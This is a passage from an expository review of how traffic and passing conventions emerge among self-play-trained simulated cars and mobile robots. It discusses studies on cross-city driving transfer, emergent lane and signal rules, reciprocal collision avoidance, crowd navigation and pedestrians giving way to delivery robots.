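In these formulas, π₀ is the anchor policy, π is the policy in training, and *o* is what the car observes. The sum is over all possible actions *a*, and the average is over the time steps of a drive. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows quickly if the new policy rarely does something that the anchor would usually do. The weight λ was 0.08.

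To see how strong this penalty is, suppose a car can only drift right or left, and in some situation the Boston policy drifts right 90% of the time.

| New policy drifts right | KL divergence | Penalty at λ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 3.82 | 0.31 |
| never | infinite | infinite |

The penalty for reversing the habit is 0.14 if the situation lasts for the whole drive, and less if it is brief. The penalty for a collision is 0.75, so the reversal is worthwhile if it prevents a crash in about one drive out of five. This comparison is rough because the training algorithm rescales its estimates of reward. The penalty for reversal therefore allows the car to change sides, but not to rule out the old action completely. Wang and colleagues also tried other weights. Larger ones kept the driving more human-like but lowered the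 success rate, and smaller ones did the opposite.

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment, imitation steered the agent towards the local convention. Here the anchor comes from a city where traffic keeps right, so the penalty discourages the cars from keeping left, and they have to learn to do so from something else.

### Why the cars learned to keep left

The reward has no term for the side of the road, but the training scenes indicate which side to use. Wang and colleagues' map of Singapore includes the direction of traffic in each lane. Their program places each moving car in a lane, facing the direction of traffic, and puts its goal farther along that lane or in one that continues from it. The car has to come within two metres of the goal, so if lanes are three metres wide, the middle of the neighbouring lane is too far away. A car that crosses to the right side of the road, where traffic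 drives in Boston, has to cross back to reach its goal.

One of the paper's comparisons supports this reading. Wang and colleagues also trained simulated drivers in Singapore from scratch, with no imitation and no anchor, and these drivers reached about 99% of their goals on average over five runs. If chance had decided the side, as it did on the grid, some runs would probably have settled on the wrong side and lowered that average.

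Drivers that imitated people in Boston and then trained there by self-play did better in Singapore than drivers that had only imitated people, but much worse than drivers that had practised on Singapore's roads.

The anchor makes the driving more human. Wang and colleagues scored realism from 0 to 1 by comparing the simulated drivers' speed, acceleration, turning, distances to other vehicles and the road edge, and similar features with recordings of people driving in the same city. The drivers trained from scratch levelled off at around 0.65 to 0.70, compared with about 0.76 for NOMAD. None of the score's nine components records which lane a car is in. On a symmetrical two-lane road, a car in the middle of the wrong lane is as far from the nearest edge as one in the middle of the correct lane, so the score could miss that a car is driving on the wrong side.

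### How much the driving side explains

NOMAD raised the share of cars that reached their goals in Singapore from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which stage of training Wang and colleagues selected. The other success rates they report show that most of this gain came from something other than learning to drive on the left.

| Driver | Test city | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates people in Boston | Boston | 55.8% |
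| Imitates people in Boston | Singapore | 42.3% |
| Imitates people in Boston | Singapore, mirrored | 44.0% |
| Imitates people in Singapore | Singapore | 55.5% |
| Imitates people in Singapore | Boston | 36.7% |
| Imitates people in Singapore | Boston, mirrored | 38.2% |
| NOMAD, from Boston | Singapore | 87.3–94.3% |

The imitation drivers performed poorly even in the city where they were trained. The Boston driver reached only 56% of its goals in Boston. Its success rate fell by about 14 percentage points in Singapore, and NOMAD's training then raised it by at least 45. Much of what the cars learned in Singapore was therefore how to drive competently, which they had not learned from 3,200 short recordings.

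Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the driving side more directly by mirroring the maps, so that traffic drove on the right in Singapore and on the left in Boston. If the wrong side had been the main problem, the unadapted drivers should have recovered most of what they had lost, but each gained less than two percentage points. Realism fell slightly in both cities, so mirroring may have made the scenes unfamiliar in other ways, in which case the test understates the effect of the driving side. But NOMAD also brought a comparable improvement when a driver moved from Boston to Pittsburgh, where people also drive on the right.

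The causes of failure point in the same direction. A car failed if it did not reach its goal within nine seconds, and Wang and colleagues sorted the failures by whether the car had also left the road or hit another vehicle:

| | Boston to Singapore, before | after NOMAD | Singapore to Boston, before | after NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road only | 33.3% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 1.3% |
| Collided only | 1.2% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
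| Both | 2.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| Ran out of time only | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
| **All failures** | **57.7%** | **7.7%** | **63.3%** | **13.6%** |

Before the extra training, 93% of the failures in Singapore and 82% of those in Boston involved no collision. Many cars could not follow the roads. In one Singapore scene, two cars trained in Boston both drifted off a narrow road within 2.4 seconds.

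A small number of collisions does not show that the cars were on the correct side. A typical test scene in Singapore started with three vehicles, about half of them moving, and the nearest neighbour was 27 metres away, so a car could spend nine seconds in the wrong lane without meeting another. It would then miss its goal and count as out of time, or drift further and count as off the road. The table also leaves out some collisions. The simulator lets cars continue after a crash, so a car that hit another and still reached its goal counts as a success.

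Denser traffic may also help explain why 11.2% of drives in Boston involved collisions, compared with only 3.9% in Singapore. The density figures that Wang and colleagues fitted to the recordings imply that Boston had about 1.8 times as many vehicles per kilometre of lane, which gives a driver with the wrong habit more chances to meet another vehicle.

### Why cars with the same habit can collide

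Training for the other side of the road caused some of the crashes. In one Boston scene, four cars used a policy trained in Singapore. One drifted left into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. A third drifted left until it was off the road. By the end, three of the four had collided, two had left the road and none had reached its goal. With NOMAD's policy, all four cars started from the same positions, kept right and arrived safely. The reverse error occurred in Singapore, where two cars using a policy trained in Boston approached each other, both drifted to their right and collided after 3.3 seconds.

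In the two-driver game, drivers who both keep right pass safely. These cars crashed even though all the cars in each test used the same policy, so no car that kept left was meeting one that kept right. Unlike drivers in the game, who are on neither side until both choose, the cars in Singapore are already on the left, as the road requires, and each has to cross the middle to get to the right.

Suppose the lanes are 3 metres wide, the cars are 1.8 metres wide, and each car starts in the middle of its lane. As both drift right at half a metre per second, the sideways distance between their centres shrinks from 3 metres to zero and then grows again on the other side. This distance is less than 1.8 metres from 1.2 to 4.8 seconds after they begin to drift, and the cars collide if they draw level during that time. They pass on the left if they draw level earlier, and on the right if they draw level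 later.

If only one car drifts, it blocks the other's lane after 2.4 seconds and keeps blocking it until it leaves. A shared habit of drifting makes the danger temporary if both cars drift at the same time. Identical networks do not guarantee that they will, because each car has its own view of the road and may start to drift earlier or later.

Even if the cars passed safely, each would then be in the lane where the other had started, while its own goal lay in the lane it had left. At the next curve or junction, the lanes would again lead the wrong way. Agreeing to keep right would be enough in an empty car park, but not on a road whose lanes are laid out for driving on the left.

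The crashes therefore show the effects of a habit that does not fit the road, rather than a clash between two groups with incompatible conventions. Such a clash would require a car from Boston to meet cars that keep left. Wang and colleagues came close to this by replaying logs of human traffic from the test city. NOMAD's drivers reached fewer goals among these recorded cars than among copies of themselves, but still far more than drivers without the extra training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the drivers had learned to merge and yield in ways that rely on the other car to respond, which a recorded car cannot do.

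## Lanes, signals and right of way that appear without being taught

The cars in Singapore could learn from lanes because their map contained them. In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained simulated cars on roads with edges but no lane markings. The cars had to reach a destination quickly without hitting anything, and the reward had no term for any traffic rule. The researchers looked for seven habits familiar from human driving: obeying signals, keeping to lanes, letting the first to arrive go first, signalling turns, sorting into fast and slow lanes, keeping a safe distance and slowing for pedestrians. They found all seven in some form, but only some of these habits are conventions.

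### The reward and the sensor

A car earned 1 for reaching its destination. If it left the road or collided with another car, it lost 1 and its run ended. Both cars in a collision lost 1, regardless of which one caused it. Each car also received two smaller penalties at every step. One increased with abrupt changes in the car's actions, and the other was the fraction of the trip remaining divided by the number of steps in a full run.

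Under these terms, a car that drives steadily to its goal in half the available time scores about 0.75, while one that never moves scores −1, the same as one that crashes at once. Waiting was heavily penalized here, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents could get stuck standing still because they faced no penalty for waiting.

Each car had a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object along evenly spaced rays, with a range of 50 metres. The network received the last five sets of readings, enough to work out how fast nearby cars were moving. To imitate glare or bad weather, Pal and colleagues blanked a random share of the rays at every step. The network also received the car's speed, the distance and direction to its goal, and the state of any traffic signal that the car was near and facing. The blanking affected only the lidar, so the network always received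 the correct signal state.

The experiments used two kinds of policy. A fixed-track policy runs the car along a set path and chooses only how hard to accelerate or brake. It trains efficiently but cannot produce lanes. A spline policy takes one observation at the start, draws a smooth curve that may depart from the middle of the road, and then controls the car's speed along that curve. In both cases all the cars shared one network, so the experiments provide little evidence about how separate learners would come to agree.

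### Traffic signals

To study signals, Pal and colleagues used a crossroads where each car had a fixed path to the opposite side. The network received a signal's three states as the numbers 0, 0.5 and 1, with no indication of which meant stop. A car alone on the map had no need to follow the signal. Cars trained in heavier traffic or with more sensor noise violated it less often. Noise also made them slow down too early, because they had trouble detecting where the crossing was. According to the project's website, *social driving*, policies trained at this artificial crossroads also worked at real ones from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded driving.

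Signals are especially useful to cars that share a neural network. These cars need a visible difference between their situations to take turns, and a signal provides one by showing a different state to each road. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, describe this kind of solution as a correlated equilibrium, in which all parties follow a reliable public signal and none gains by ignoring it. They count the meanings of red and green among arbitrary everyday conventions.

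Pal and colleagues added the colours after training. For each trained policy, they watched the cars drive and then chose, from the six ways of matching the signal's three states to red, yellow and green, the one that fitted human practice. This is reasonable because the colours are arbitrary for people too, but it guarantees some of the agreement, because cars will appear to go on green if the state on which they go is called "green". The experiment therefore shows that the cars used the signal to take turns, but not that they would obey a human traffic signal.

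The matching had to be done separately for each policy, which suggests that the states took on different meanings in different training runs. If so, a car from one run could drive into the path of a car from another, because each would be responding to a state it treats as green.

### Lanes and turn signals

To study lanes, Pal and colleagues used the spline policy and measured how far each car drove from the middle of the road. In light traffic, the cars moved through the junction as if it had a roundabout. In a version with four cars, each kept to a lane only until it had crossed the junction, because the starting positions ruled out collisions after that point. With eight cars, they kept to two lanes on the right-hand side of the road all the way to their destinations. Cars that started further to the left took the inner lane, and the others took the outer one.

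A single group that drives on the right is weaker evidence of an arbitrary choice than Lerer and Peysakhovich's runs, which ended on different sides. An overlooked asymmetry in the simulator could have pushed the group to the right.

Cars kept to the lanes more consistently when sensor noise removed 25% or 50% of the rays, but training went badly when it removed 75%.

Noise had a similar effect on signalling. Each car could send one bit to the car behind it. With perfect sensors, the bit had no visible connection to what the sender was about to do. A car with such sensors can clearly see the vehicle ahead turning, so it has little use for a warning. Videos on *social driving* show that with noisy sensors, cars turning right tended to send one value, while cars turning left or going straight tended to send the other. The link between message and heading grew stronger as the noise increased.

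### Why crowding and poor sight make rules useful

We can estimate from the reward when stopping at a signal is worthwhile. Suppose a car reaches a red signal halfway to its goal, and waiting would take a tenth of the run. Waiting lowers the car's reward by 0.05. A crash lowers it by about 2, because the car loses 1 and also misses the 1 it would have earned by arriving. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if driving on would cause a crash more than about one time in 40.

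On an empty road, there is no risk of collision, and the best policy ignores the signal. With a few other cars and perfect sensors, a car can detect when the crossing is clear and go then, whatever the signal shows. In heavier traffic, the crossing is clear less often and a misjudged gap is more likely to end in a crash. Missing sensor rays add to the risk because a crossing that appears clear may contain a car. The signal is then the better guide because sensor noise does not affect it. Lanes similarly help because a car that may detect oncoming traffic too late is safer in a part of the road that oncoming traffic does not use.

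Noise at 75% probably does harm because it leaves the network so little to learn from. The network sees each ray five times and needs at least two readings to tell whether an object is getting closer.

| Rays missing at each step | Chance that a ray is blank all five times | Chance of at least two readings |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 50% | 3% | 81% |
| 75% | 24% | 37% |

A nearby car crosses several rays and rarely vanishes completely. A distant car may cross only one or two, so at 75% the network often cannot estimate its speed.

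Noise is not essential, however. The eight cars that formed two lanes on the right had perfect sensors, so crowding was enough to produce lanes at that junction. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports later city-scale training with perfect sight, in which hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one of 63 test scenes.

In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) trained a pedestrian and a driver, each with its own policy, and compared their behaviour with recordings of real people at a zebra crossing without signals. They tested four versions of the model, with no human limits, limited sight, limited control of movement, or both limits. The version with both matched the recordings best. Limited sight made the agents more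 cautious and their braking less abrupt. The noise in this model is closer to human vision than missing rays are, because errors in judging another road user's position grow roughly with the square of the distance. The study supports the idea that imperfect sight makes driving more human-like, but it covers only meetings between one pedestrian and one car, which are too simple for lanes to form.

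People also rely more on a convention when they can't see what the other person is doing. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) repeatedly asked 40 pairs to choose between two coloured squares and gave them points whenever both partners chose the same colour. A pair could succeed every time by ranking all seven colours in the same order. Some pairs could see each other's screens and others could not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many pairs reached a shared ranking, but the rankings were more stable when partners could not see each other's choices. Of the nine pairs that appeared to share a ranking while they could see each other's screens, three lost it once a partition blocked the view, apparently because one partner had only been copying the other.

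The stakes also affect how stable a convention is. In Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment, 284 pairs steered towards two targets, one worth 1 cent and the other worth more, and earned nothing if both went for the same one. Among pairs who could change course at any moment, habits were least stable when the better target was worth 2 cents and most stable when it was worth 4. Being able to react replaced a convention only when little money was at stake. The penalty for a crash was always 1 for Pal and colleagues' cars, so their results don't show how much the size of the penalty contributed.

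### Who goes first

Pal and colleagues checked whether the first car to arrive at a junction copied from nuScenes was also the first to leave. By the end of training, that car left first 85.25 ± 8.9% of the time.

Cars would get part of this score without following any rule. If a car needs three seconds to cross and the next one arrives five seconds later, the first will leave first even if neither reacts to the other. The score would be more informative if it covered only cars that arrived close together, or if it were compared with the score of cars that ignore arrival order.

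They attribute the habit to its efficiency, because serving cars in order of arrival gives the shortest average wait when all cars take about equally long to cross. So does any other order, as long as the junction never stands empty. Suppose car A arrives one second before car B, another car blocks the junction for two seconds after A arrives, and each crossing takes three seconds. If A goes first, A waits two seconds and B waits four. If B goes first, B waits one and A waits five. The total is six either way, though the longest wait is shorter when A goes first.

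Priority by arrival order is one of several workable conventions, and it has the advantage of being fair. Many human priority rules depend on position instead, such as Sweden's rule of yielding to traffic from the right.

### Fast lanes on the other side

The fast lanes appeared on a straight one-way road. Each car had a rating that scaled its acceleration and top speed, and the spline policy could use this rating when drawing the car's path. Faster cars moved to the right and slower ones to the left. If they had all stayed in the middle, the slow cars would have held up the fast ones.

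The simulated cars sorted themselves by speed, with the slowest in the left lane. In countries that drive on the right, people do the opposite and leave the left lane to faster traffic, so a human driver who moved left to overtake would end up behind the slowest cars. Sorting by speed was useful in itself, but the choice of side was arbitrary because the simulated road had no oncoming traffic and nothing in the reward favoured either side.

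The sorting also happened without any overtaking. Each car chose one curve at the start and had to follow it, which Pal and colleagues acknowledge prevented lane changing from emerging.

### Distances to cars and pedestrians

For following distance, Pal and colleagues could compare their cars with people. They defined the safe distance as the space a car needs to slow to the speed of the car ahead:

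safe distance = (difference in speed)² / (2 × strongest braking)

The simulated cars kept at least this distance 98.45% of the time. Human drivers, measured from 64,386 labelled cars in nuScenes, did so 99.56% of the time. The simulated cars therefore came closer than this about three and a half times as often as human drivers (1.55% against 0.44%).

The limit is also lenient. If the strongest braking is 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 15 metres per second behind one travelling at 10 needs a gap of only 2.5 metres. If both are travelling at 15, the limit requires no gap, although stopping from that speed takes 22.5 metres. A tailgater would pass this test, so it cannot show whether the cars followed each other the way people do.

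In the pedestrian test, up to ten people walked across a crosswalk at constant speed, and a car that hit one received a penalty of 1 and its run ended. Most cars slowed down, stayed more than 6 metres away and kept enough distance to stop. They learned to avoid hitting people, which the reward directly encouraged. Because the pedestrians never waited at the kerb, the cars had no opportunity to follow the norm of giving way to someone who is waiting safely.

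*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a simple reward would be enough to produce human-like coordination. It compares two agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One was trained on the task reward alone. The other earned extra reward for predictable outcomes, for aligning its values with the other side's, and for taking account of which side had the advantage. Only the second agent coordinated the way successful human pairs do. Its success is less surprising because it was rewarded for the principles behind such coordination, but the first agent's failure shows that training on the task reward alone did not produce them in this game.

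### Which of the seven are conventions

Five of the seven habits combine a useful arrangement with an arbitrary choice. The other two are simply careful driving.

| Habit | What makes it useful | What is arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying signals | Crossing traffic takes turns | Which state means "go" |
| Keeping to lanes | Opposing traffic stays apart | Left or right |
| Right of way | One car goes while the other waits | Arrival order or another rule |
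| Signalling turns | The car behind gets a warning | Which bit means "right" |
| Fast lanes | Slow cars do not block fast ones | Which side is fast |
| Following distance | A car can slow down in time | Nothing |
| Slowing for pedestrians | A car can stop in time | Nothing |

The agents' habits resemble human practice more closely in their function than in their arbitrary details. The fast lane was on the opposite side from the human one, and the signals matched human colours only after the researchers assigned the colours. An engineer who wanted such cars to drive among people would have to specify these details separately.

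The seven habits are also weak evidence of how humanlike the driving was overall, because Pal and colleagues chose them from human driving. Their list would have left out any regularity that no human driver follows.

The cars learned to obey signals without fault or fines, but only as far as doing so helped them. A human driver who runs a red light and causes a crash normally takes the blame, but here the car with the green light lost as much as the one that ran the red. The cars were more likely to run a red light when their sensors were good enough to show that the crossing was clear. The law requires people to stop at a red light even on an empty road at night, when they gain nothing by it.

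## Robots that must pass people and each other

Pal and colleagues' cars had road edges and signals to help them avoid each other. A robot in a corridor or cafeteria usually has neither, and the people coming towards it don't follow marked lanes. Engineers first approached this problem with geometry and later with learning.

### Splitting the swerve

In an early method, the velocity obstacle, a robot works out which of its possible velocities would lead to a collision if a nearby person or object kept its current speed and direction. It then picks a velocity outside that set. This works well around objects that do not react, but if two robots both use it, each swerves far enough to avoid the collision alone because it assumes the other will not swerve.

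Two robots that start 6 metres apart and approach head-on at half a metre per second each will meet in six seconds. If they need 60 centimetres between their centres to pass, they must move apart sideways at a combined speed of about 0.1 metres per second.

| Step | Each robot makes the whole swerve | Each robot makes half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both head straight for each other | Both head straight for each other |
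| 2 | Both move to their right at 0.1 m/s, twice what is needed | Both move to their right at 0.05 m/s, just enough together |
| 3 | The other's swerve is enough by itself, so both straighten | The other's swerve is not enough by itself, so both hold their course |
| 4 | They are on a collision course again, so both swerve again | They hold their course and pass |

The robots in the middle column oscillate even though they chose the same side. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha (2008), in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, removed this oscillation by having each robot choose a velocity halfway between its current one and one that would avoid the collision without the other's help. In this method, called reciprocal collision avoidance, the robots can share the swerve unequally, as long as their shares add up to the whole swerve. If the other party does nothing,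 the robot makes half of the remaining swerve each time it recalculates, so it still gets past, but later.

Van den Berg and colleagues proved that two such robots will not collide if both choose the same side. If one moves to its right and the other to its left, they head towards the same wall and stay on a collision course. They automatically choose the same side if each picks the safe velocity closest to its current one. But Snape, van den Berg and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle* that robots usually pick the safe velocity closest to the direction of their goal, and that a third robot can get in the way. Two robots may then choose different sides and keep correcting themselves, as people sometimes do when they meet on a pavement, in extreme cases forever.

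Their remedy defines a correct side for each meeting, based on which way the robots are already moving relative to each other. A robot that takes the correct side makes half the swerve, and one that tries the other side has to make all of it. Five small robots using this method crossed a circle at the same time without oscillations or stand-offs. The correct side can be left in one meeting and right in the next, so the robots have no general convention about sides. They coordinate because they all apply the same calculation to nearly the same measurements, which in this experiment came from one overhead camera.

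### Why a robot can freeze in a crowd

People do not follow that calculation. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tried reciprocal velocity obstacles in a university cafeteria and judged them unsuitable. Noisy tracking data made the robot behave erratically, and it could fail to respond to a single person walking straight at it.

A robot can also go wrong by expecting no cooperation. If it predicts people's paths as though they won't react to it, and its uncertainty grows the further ahead it looks, the area where someone might be quickly expands to cover the whole floor. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem. The planner judges every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. People get through the same crowd because others make room for them.

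The cafeteria experiment tested how much it helps a robot to predict that people will cooperate with it. Over about three months, Trautman and colleagues completed 488 runs in which a robot had to travel 6 metres through lunchtime crowds. They gave it a sun hat and a roughly human-sized torso because people had overlooked an earlier version. One planner predicted people's paths independently of the robot's. Another predicted everyone's paths jointly, including the robot's, and treated combinations of paths that brought anyone too close together as unlikely, so its predictions included people making room. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

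The planner that expected no cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 for the cooperative one. This comparison overstates the benefit because the cooperative planner ran in thinner crowds on average. Based on the counts Trautman and colleagues give for each level of crowding, the cooperative planner would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs in the same mix of crowds as the other planner. Expecting cooperation therefore still roughly halved the rate of unsafe runs. Neither planner was safe above 0.8 people per square metre.

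The non-cooperative planner often failed because it crept along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. A simpler planner, which only drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for people, was always safe but came to a standstill above 0.55 people per square metre. Human operators steering the robot by remote control did better than the planners at every density, so there was usually a way through.

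### Robots that learned to pass on the right

In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Chen, Everett and colleagues trained simulated robots to avoid each other. Each robot knew its own goal and preferred speed. It could see the other robots' positions, velocities and sizes, but not their goals. The reward favoured reaching the goal quickly and penalised collisions and near misses. All the robots used the same policy, so each learned with partners that avoided collisions the way it did.

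When two identical robots had to swap places, they passed each other on the right, although the reward had no term for which side they used. They still did so when one started slightly out of line with the other, and switched to the left only when the offset was large enough to make that quicker. But two robots that differed in size and preferred speed tended to pass on the left.

Chen and colleagues explain that the network receives position, velocity, size and goal together, so its choice of side need not depend on position alone. They add that the habits depend largely on the network's initial values and on the random situations used in training.

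A rule such as "pass on the right if the robots are alike and on the left if they are not" can work well among these robots as long as they all apply it, and it would count as a convention. But a person who saw two identical robots pass on the right could not guess from this that a larger, faster one would go left.

### A penalty for the wrong side

Chen and colleagues made the robots follow a human rule by adding a small penalty to the reward. To teach keeping right, they penalised a robot when an oncoming robot was 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to its right, so robots learned to keep oncoming traffic on their left. They also penalised a robot for having a slower one just ahead on its left, which taught overtaking on the left, and they defined a third penalty zone for crossing paths. Mirroring the zones teaches the keep-left rules.

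The zones do not have to be precise, because the penalty only has to make one of two equally good solutions slightly better. Training took 700 episodes with the original zones and 1,250 with zones 30% smaller, and both produced similar behaviour. Larger zones could make training unstable.

Even with the penalty, a policy that began by passing on the wrong side was slow to change. A path can take several hundred steps, and random changes to single steps rarely take a robot round the other side. Chen and colleagues therefore mirrored some of the training paths, so that the network also trained on examples of passing on the other side. Without the mirrored paths, some policies still passed on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes.

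They then tested the policies in 200 random situations, each paired with its mirror image so that the test favoured neither side. For comparison, they included ORCA, a later version of reciprocal collision avoidance with fixed geometric rules. These are the results for two robots:

| Policy | Passes on the right | Overtakes on the left | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 55% | 50% | 0.46 s |
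| Learned, no side penalty | 90% | 37% | 0.27 s |
| Learned, keep-right penalty | 98% | 83% | 0.31 s |
| Learned, keep-left penalty | 2% | 14% | 0.30 s |

Delay is the extra time a robot takes compared with driving straight to its goal at its preferred speed. Following a human rule increased it by only a few hundredths of a second. The robots sometimes broke the rule because a long detour would have lowered their reward more than the penalty did, though in perfectly symmetrical meetings they always chose the intended side. Groups of four robots followed the rules less consistently, at 88% for passing on the right and 70% for overtaking on the left. The test counted how often robots entered the zones where the penalty applied, so it shows that the penalty worked as designed, but not that people would find the driving natural.

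Chen and colleagues also drove a real robot with the keep-right policy through a busy university building at 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace. It travelled to ten random goals, on average more than 50 metres apart. About ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it, which works out to at least 70 people over the trial. A safety driver walked behind and never had to intervene. The robot generally passed people on the right and overtook them on the left, but the researchers did not count how often. They did not run the policy without the penalty in the building, so the trial cannot show how much difference the rule made to pedestrians.

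### Whether efficient avoidance explains human rules

Chen and colleagues conjecture that social norms emerge when people avoid each other reciprocally and try not to lose time, rather than being a set of precise rules. (Strictly speaking, the passing side is a convention, not a norm.) Their robots provide some support, since learning to save time while avoiding each other was enough to produce a fairly consistent way of breaking ties. ORCA, which is also reciprocal, showed almost no preference for either side in the same test, so the test itself did not create the learned robots' bias.

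But the robots' habits differed from human rules in two ways. Without the penalty, they usually passed on the right and overtook on the right too, which mixes the keep-right and keep-left rules. They also changed sides depending on size and speed, whereas people who keep right do so for both children and adults. Efficient avoidance may therefore explain why a group has some way of breaking ties, but not why people have one simple rule for everyone.

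The difference may arise because the robots all shared a network, which can store a separate habit for every combination of size and speed as easily as a single habit. People learn from a limited number of encounters with strangers, so a simple rule is easier for them to pick up. Testing this would require robots that learn separately, and many training runs to see how often they settle on each side. The starting network also learned from example paths, which could have biased it.

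Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar habit in more realistic robots. In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, they trained up to 512 simulated four-legged robots together and then put the policy on six real ones. Each robot had one forward-facing depth camera and could not communicate with the others. Without being programmed to, the robots yielded to the right when they met head-on, paused before bottlenecks, and crossed a narrow bridge in two teams of three from opposite ends. With policies trained on one robot at a time, passing in crowds was less orderly and fewer robots reached their goals, so learning among others clearly mattered. But every robot ran an identical copy of the policy, so their shared habit of yielding to the right is no stronger evidence of a human-like convention than the behaviour of Chen and colleagues' robots.

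### Signalling a side to people

Recent trials with people suggest that a robot can do well without following the local convention if it makes its choice obvious early. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a 2-metre-wide hallway while a robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot. Some signalled which side they would pass on by moving to that side early, one made its destination clear, and one gave no deliberate signal.

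Goyal and colleagues measured how long before their closest approach the robot and the person were already on course to pass with at least 80 centimetres between their centres. They also estimated how much of the avoidance the robot did.

| Robot's strategy | Settled before closest point | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces the side already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
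| Signals the side the person seems less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Signals a side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| No signal | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Signals its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

People had a preferred side, and 69% of all encounters ended on it. The share was highest when the robot signalled only its destination (81%) or nothing (76%), because the person then chose the side. When the robot chose a side at random, only 51% of encounters ended on the preferred side, but they were settled about a second earlier. A clear early signal was apparently more useful than the convention when only two parties met. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) had already proposed that a robot should commit to a side, because a robot and a person with conflicting biases can otherwise block each other.

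The advantage may not come from the signal alone, because a robot that moves aside early also clears the way. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects are hard to separate. Participants' answers about how quickly they could tell where the robot was heading did not differ significantly between versions.

People did between 77% and 91% of the avoiding in these meetings, so an assumption that they and the robot made equal effort would have been very inaccurate. People may have done more partly because the robot was slow, moving at 0.33 metres per second against about 1.1 for the walkers.

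In a second study, another 45 people listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. They still settled encounters earlier with the two adaptive robots (2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest point) than with the one that gave no signal (0.81 seconds), although they did not rate the robots differently. Signalling with movement seems to help even when people pay little attention to the robot.

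### Stopping, predicting and keeping to one side

People do not necessarily like a robot that stops for them, even though it may be safe. In a pilot study for *Look Further* (2026), on delivery robots in residential buildings, ten people met a robot in a straight corridor. They generally rated it lowest when it stopped at a set distance from them. It also seemed less safe when it moved aside abruptly at 2 or 4 metres. Some people were uneasy even when it kept to one side throughout, because they could not tell whether it might suddenly change position. Someone who trusted the robot to follow a passing convention would have less reason to worry about a sudden move.

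Better prediction does not automatically help either. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026), ten young men walked towards a robot in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. Measures of safety improved when the robot reacted to the time left before a collision instead of to distance. Adding a two-second prediction of both parties' movements brought little further benefit, and the participants' ratings did not differ significantly. The prediction assumed that people would keep the same speed and direction, so it did not account for them adjusting to the robot, which Trautman and colleagues found useful to expect. However, the corridor held only one pedestrian at a time, so a better prediction could have improved little.

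People seem to want robots to follow familiar traffic rules when overtaking. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) reports an online survey about a slow self-driving cart. When everyone was walking the same way along a corridor, respondents preferred the cart on the left to the middle or the right. When the cart came up behind them, their most common reason for stepping to the right was to avoid disturbing people coming the other way on the left. Both answers fit the rules that agents learned with Chen and colleagues' penalty, though the respondents did not have to move out of the way of a real cart.

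These designs are hard to rank against each other. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, compared more than 100 studies of learned robot navigation and found no standard measures of social behaviour.

### Who gives way on the pavement

On the streets of Seoul, people have adapted to delivery robots more than the robots have adapted to people. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), Cheon and Shin spent a week walking alongside robots at each of two sites where the robots had operated for more than a year. People consistently gave way. The robots rarely moved aside first, and instead sounded a horn or played a recorded request to let them pass. At the busier site, many people were on the phone and did not look down, so they often noticed the knee-high robots only at the last moment.

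When a robot will not step aside, a pedestrian's best response is to do so. The resulting pattern may be stable, but the pedestrians do nearly all the adjusting. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) calls this "robot privilege" and reports that delivery robots used horns and voice messages almost exclusively on people, while they quietly went round dogs, signs, boxes and other robots. One robot honked repeatedly at a person who was handing out leaflets and absorbed in a phone, but silently went round a barking dog. Since the robots could evidently go round obstacles, people were making room because the robots' design left it to them.

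## City driving learned by self-play: which traffic rules appear and which do not

Designers of simulated city traffic reward cars for following some traffic rules and build others into the map. Cars that learn by self-play have to discover the rest, so we can credit them with inventing a rule only after checking that the designers did not supply it.

### 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

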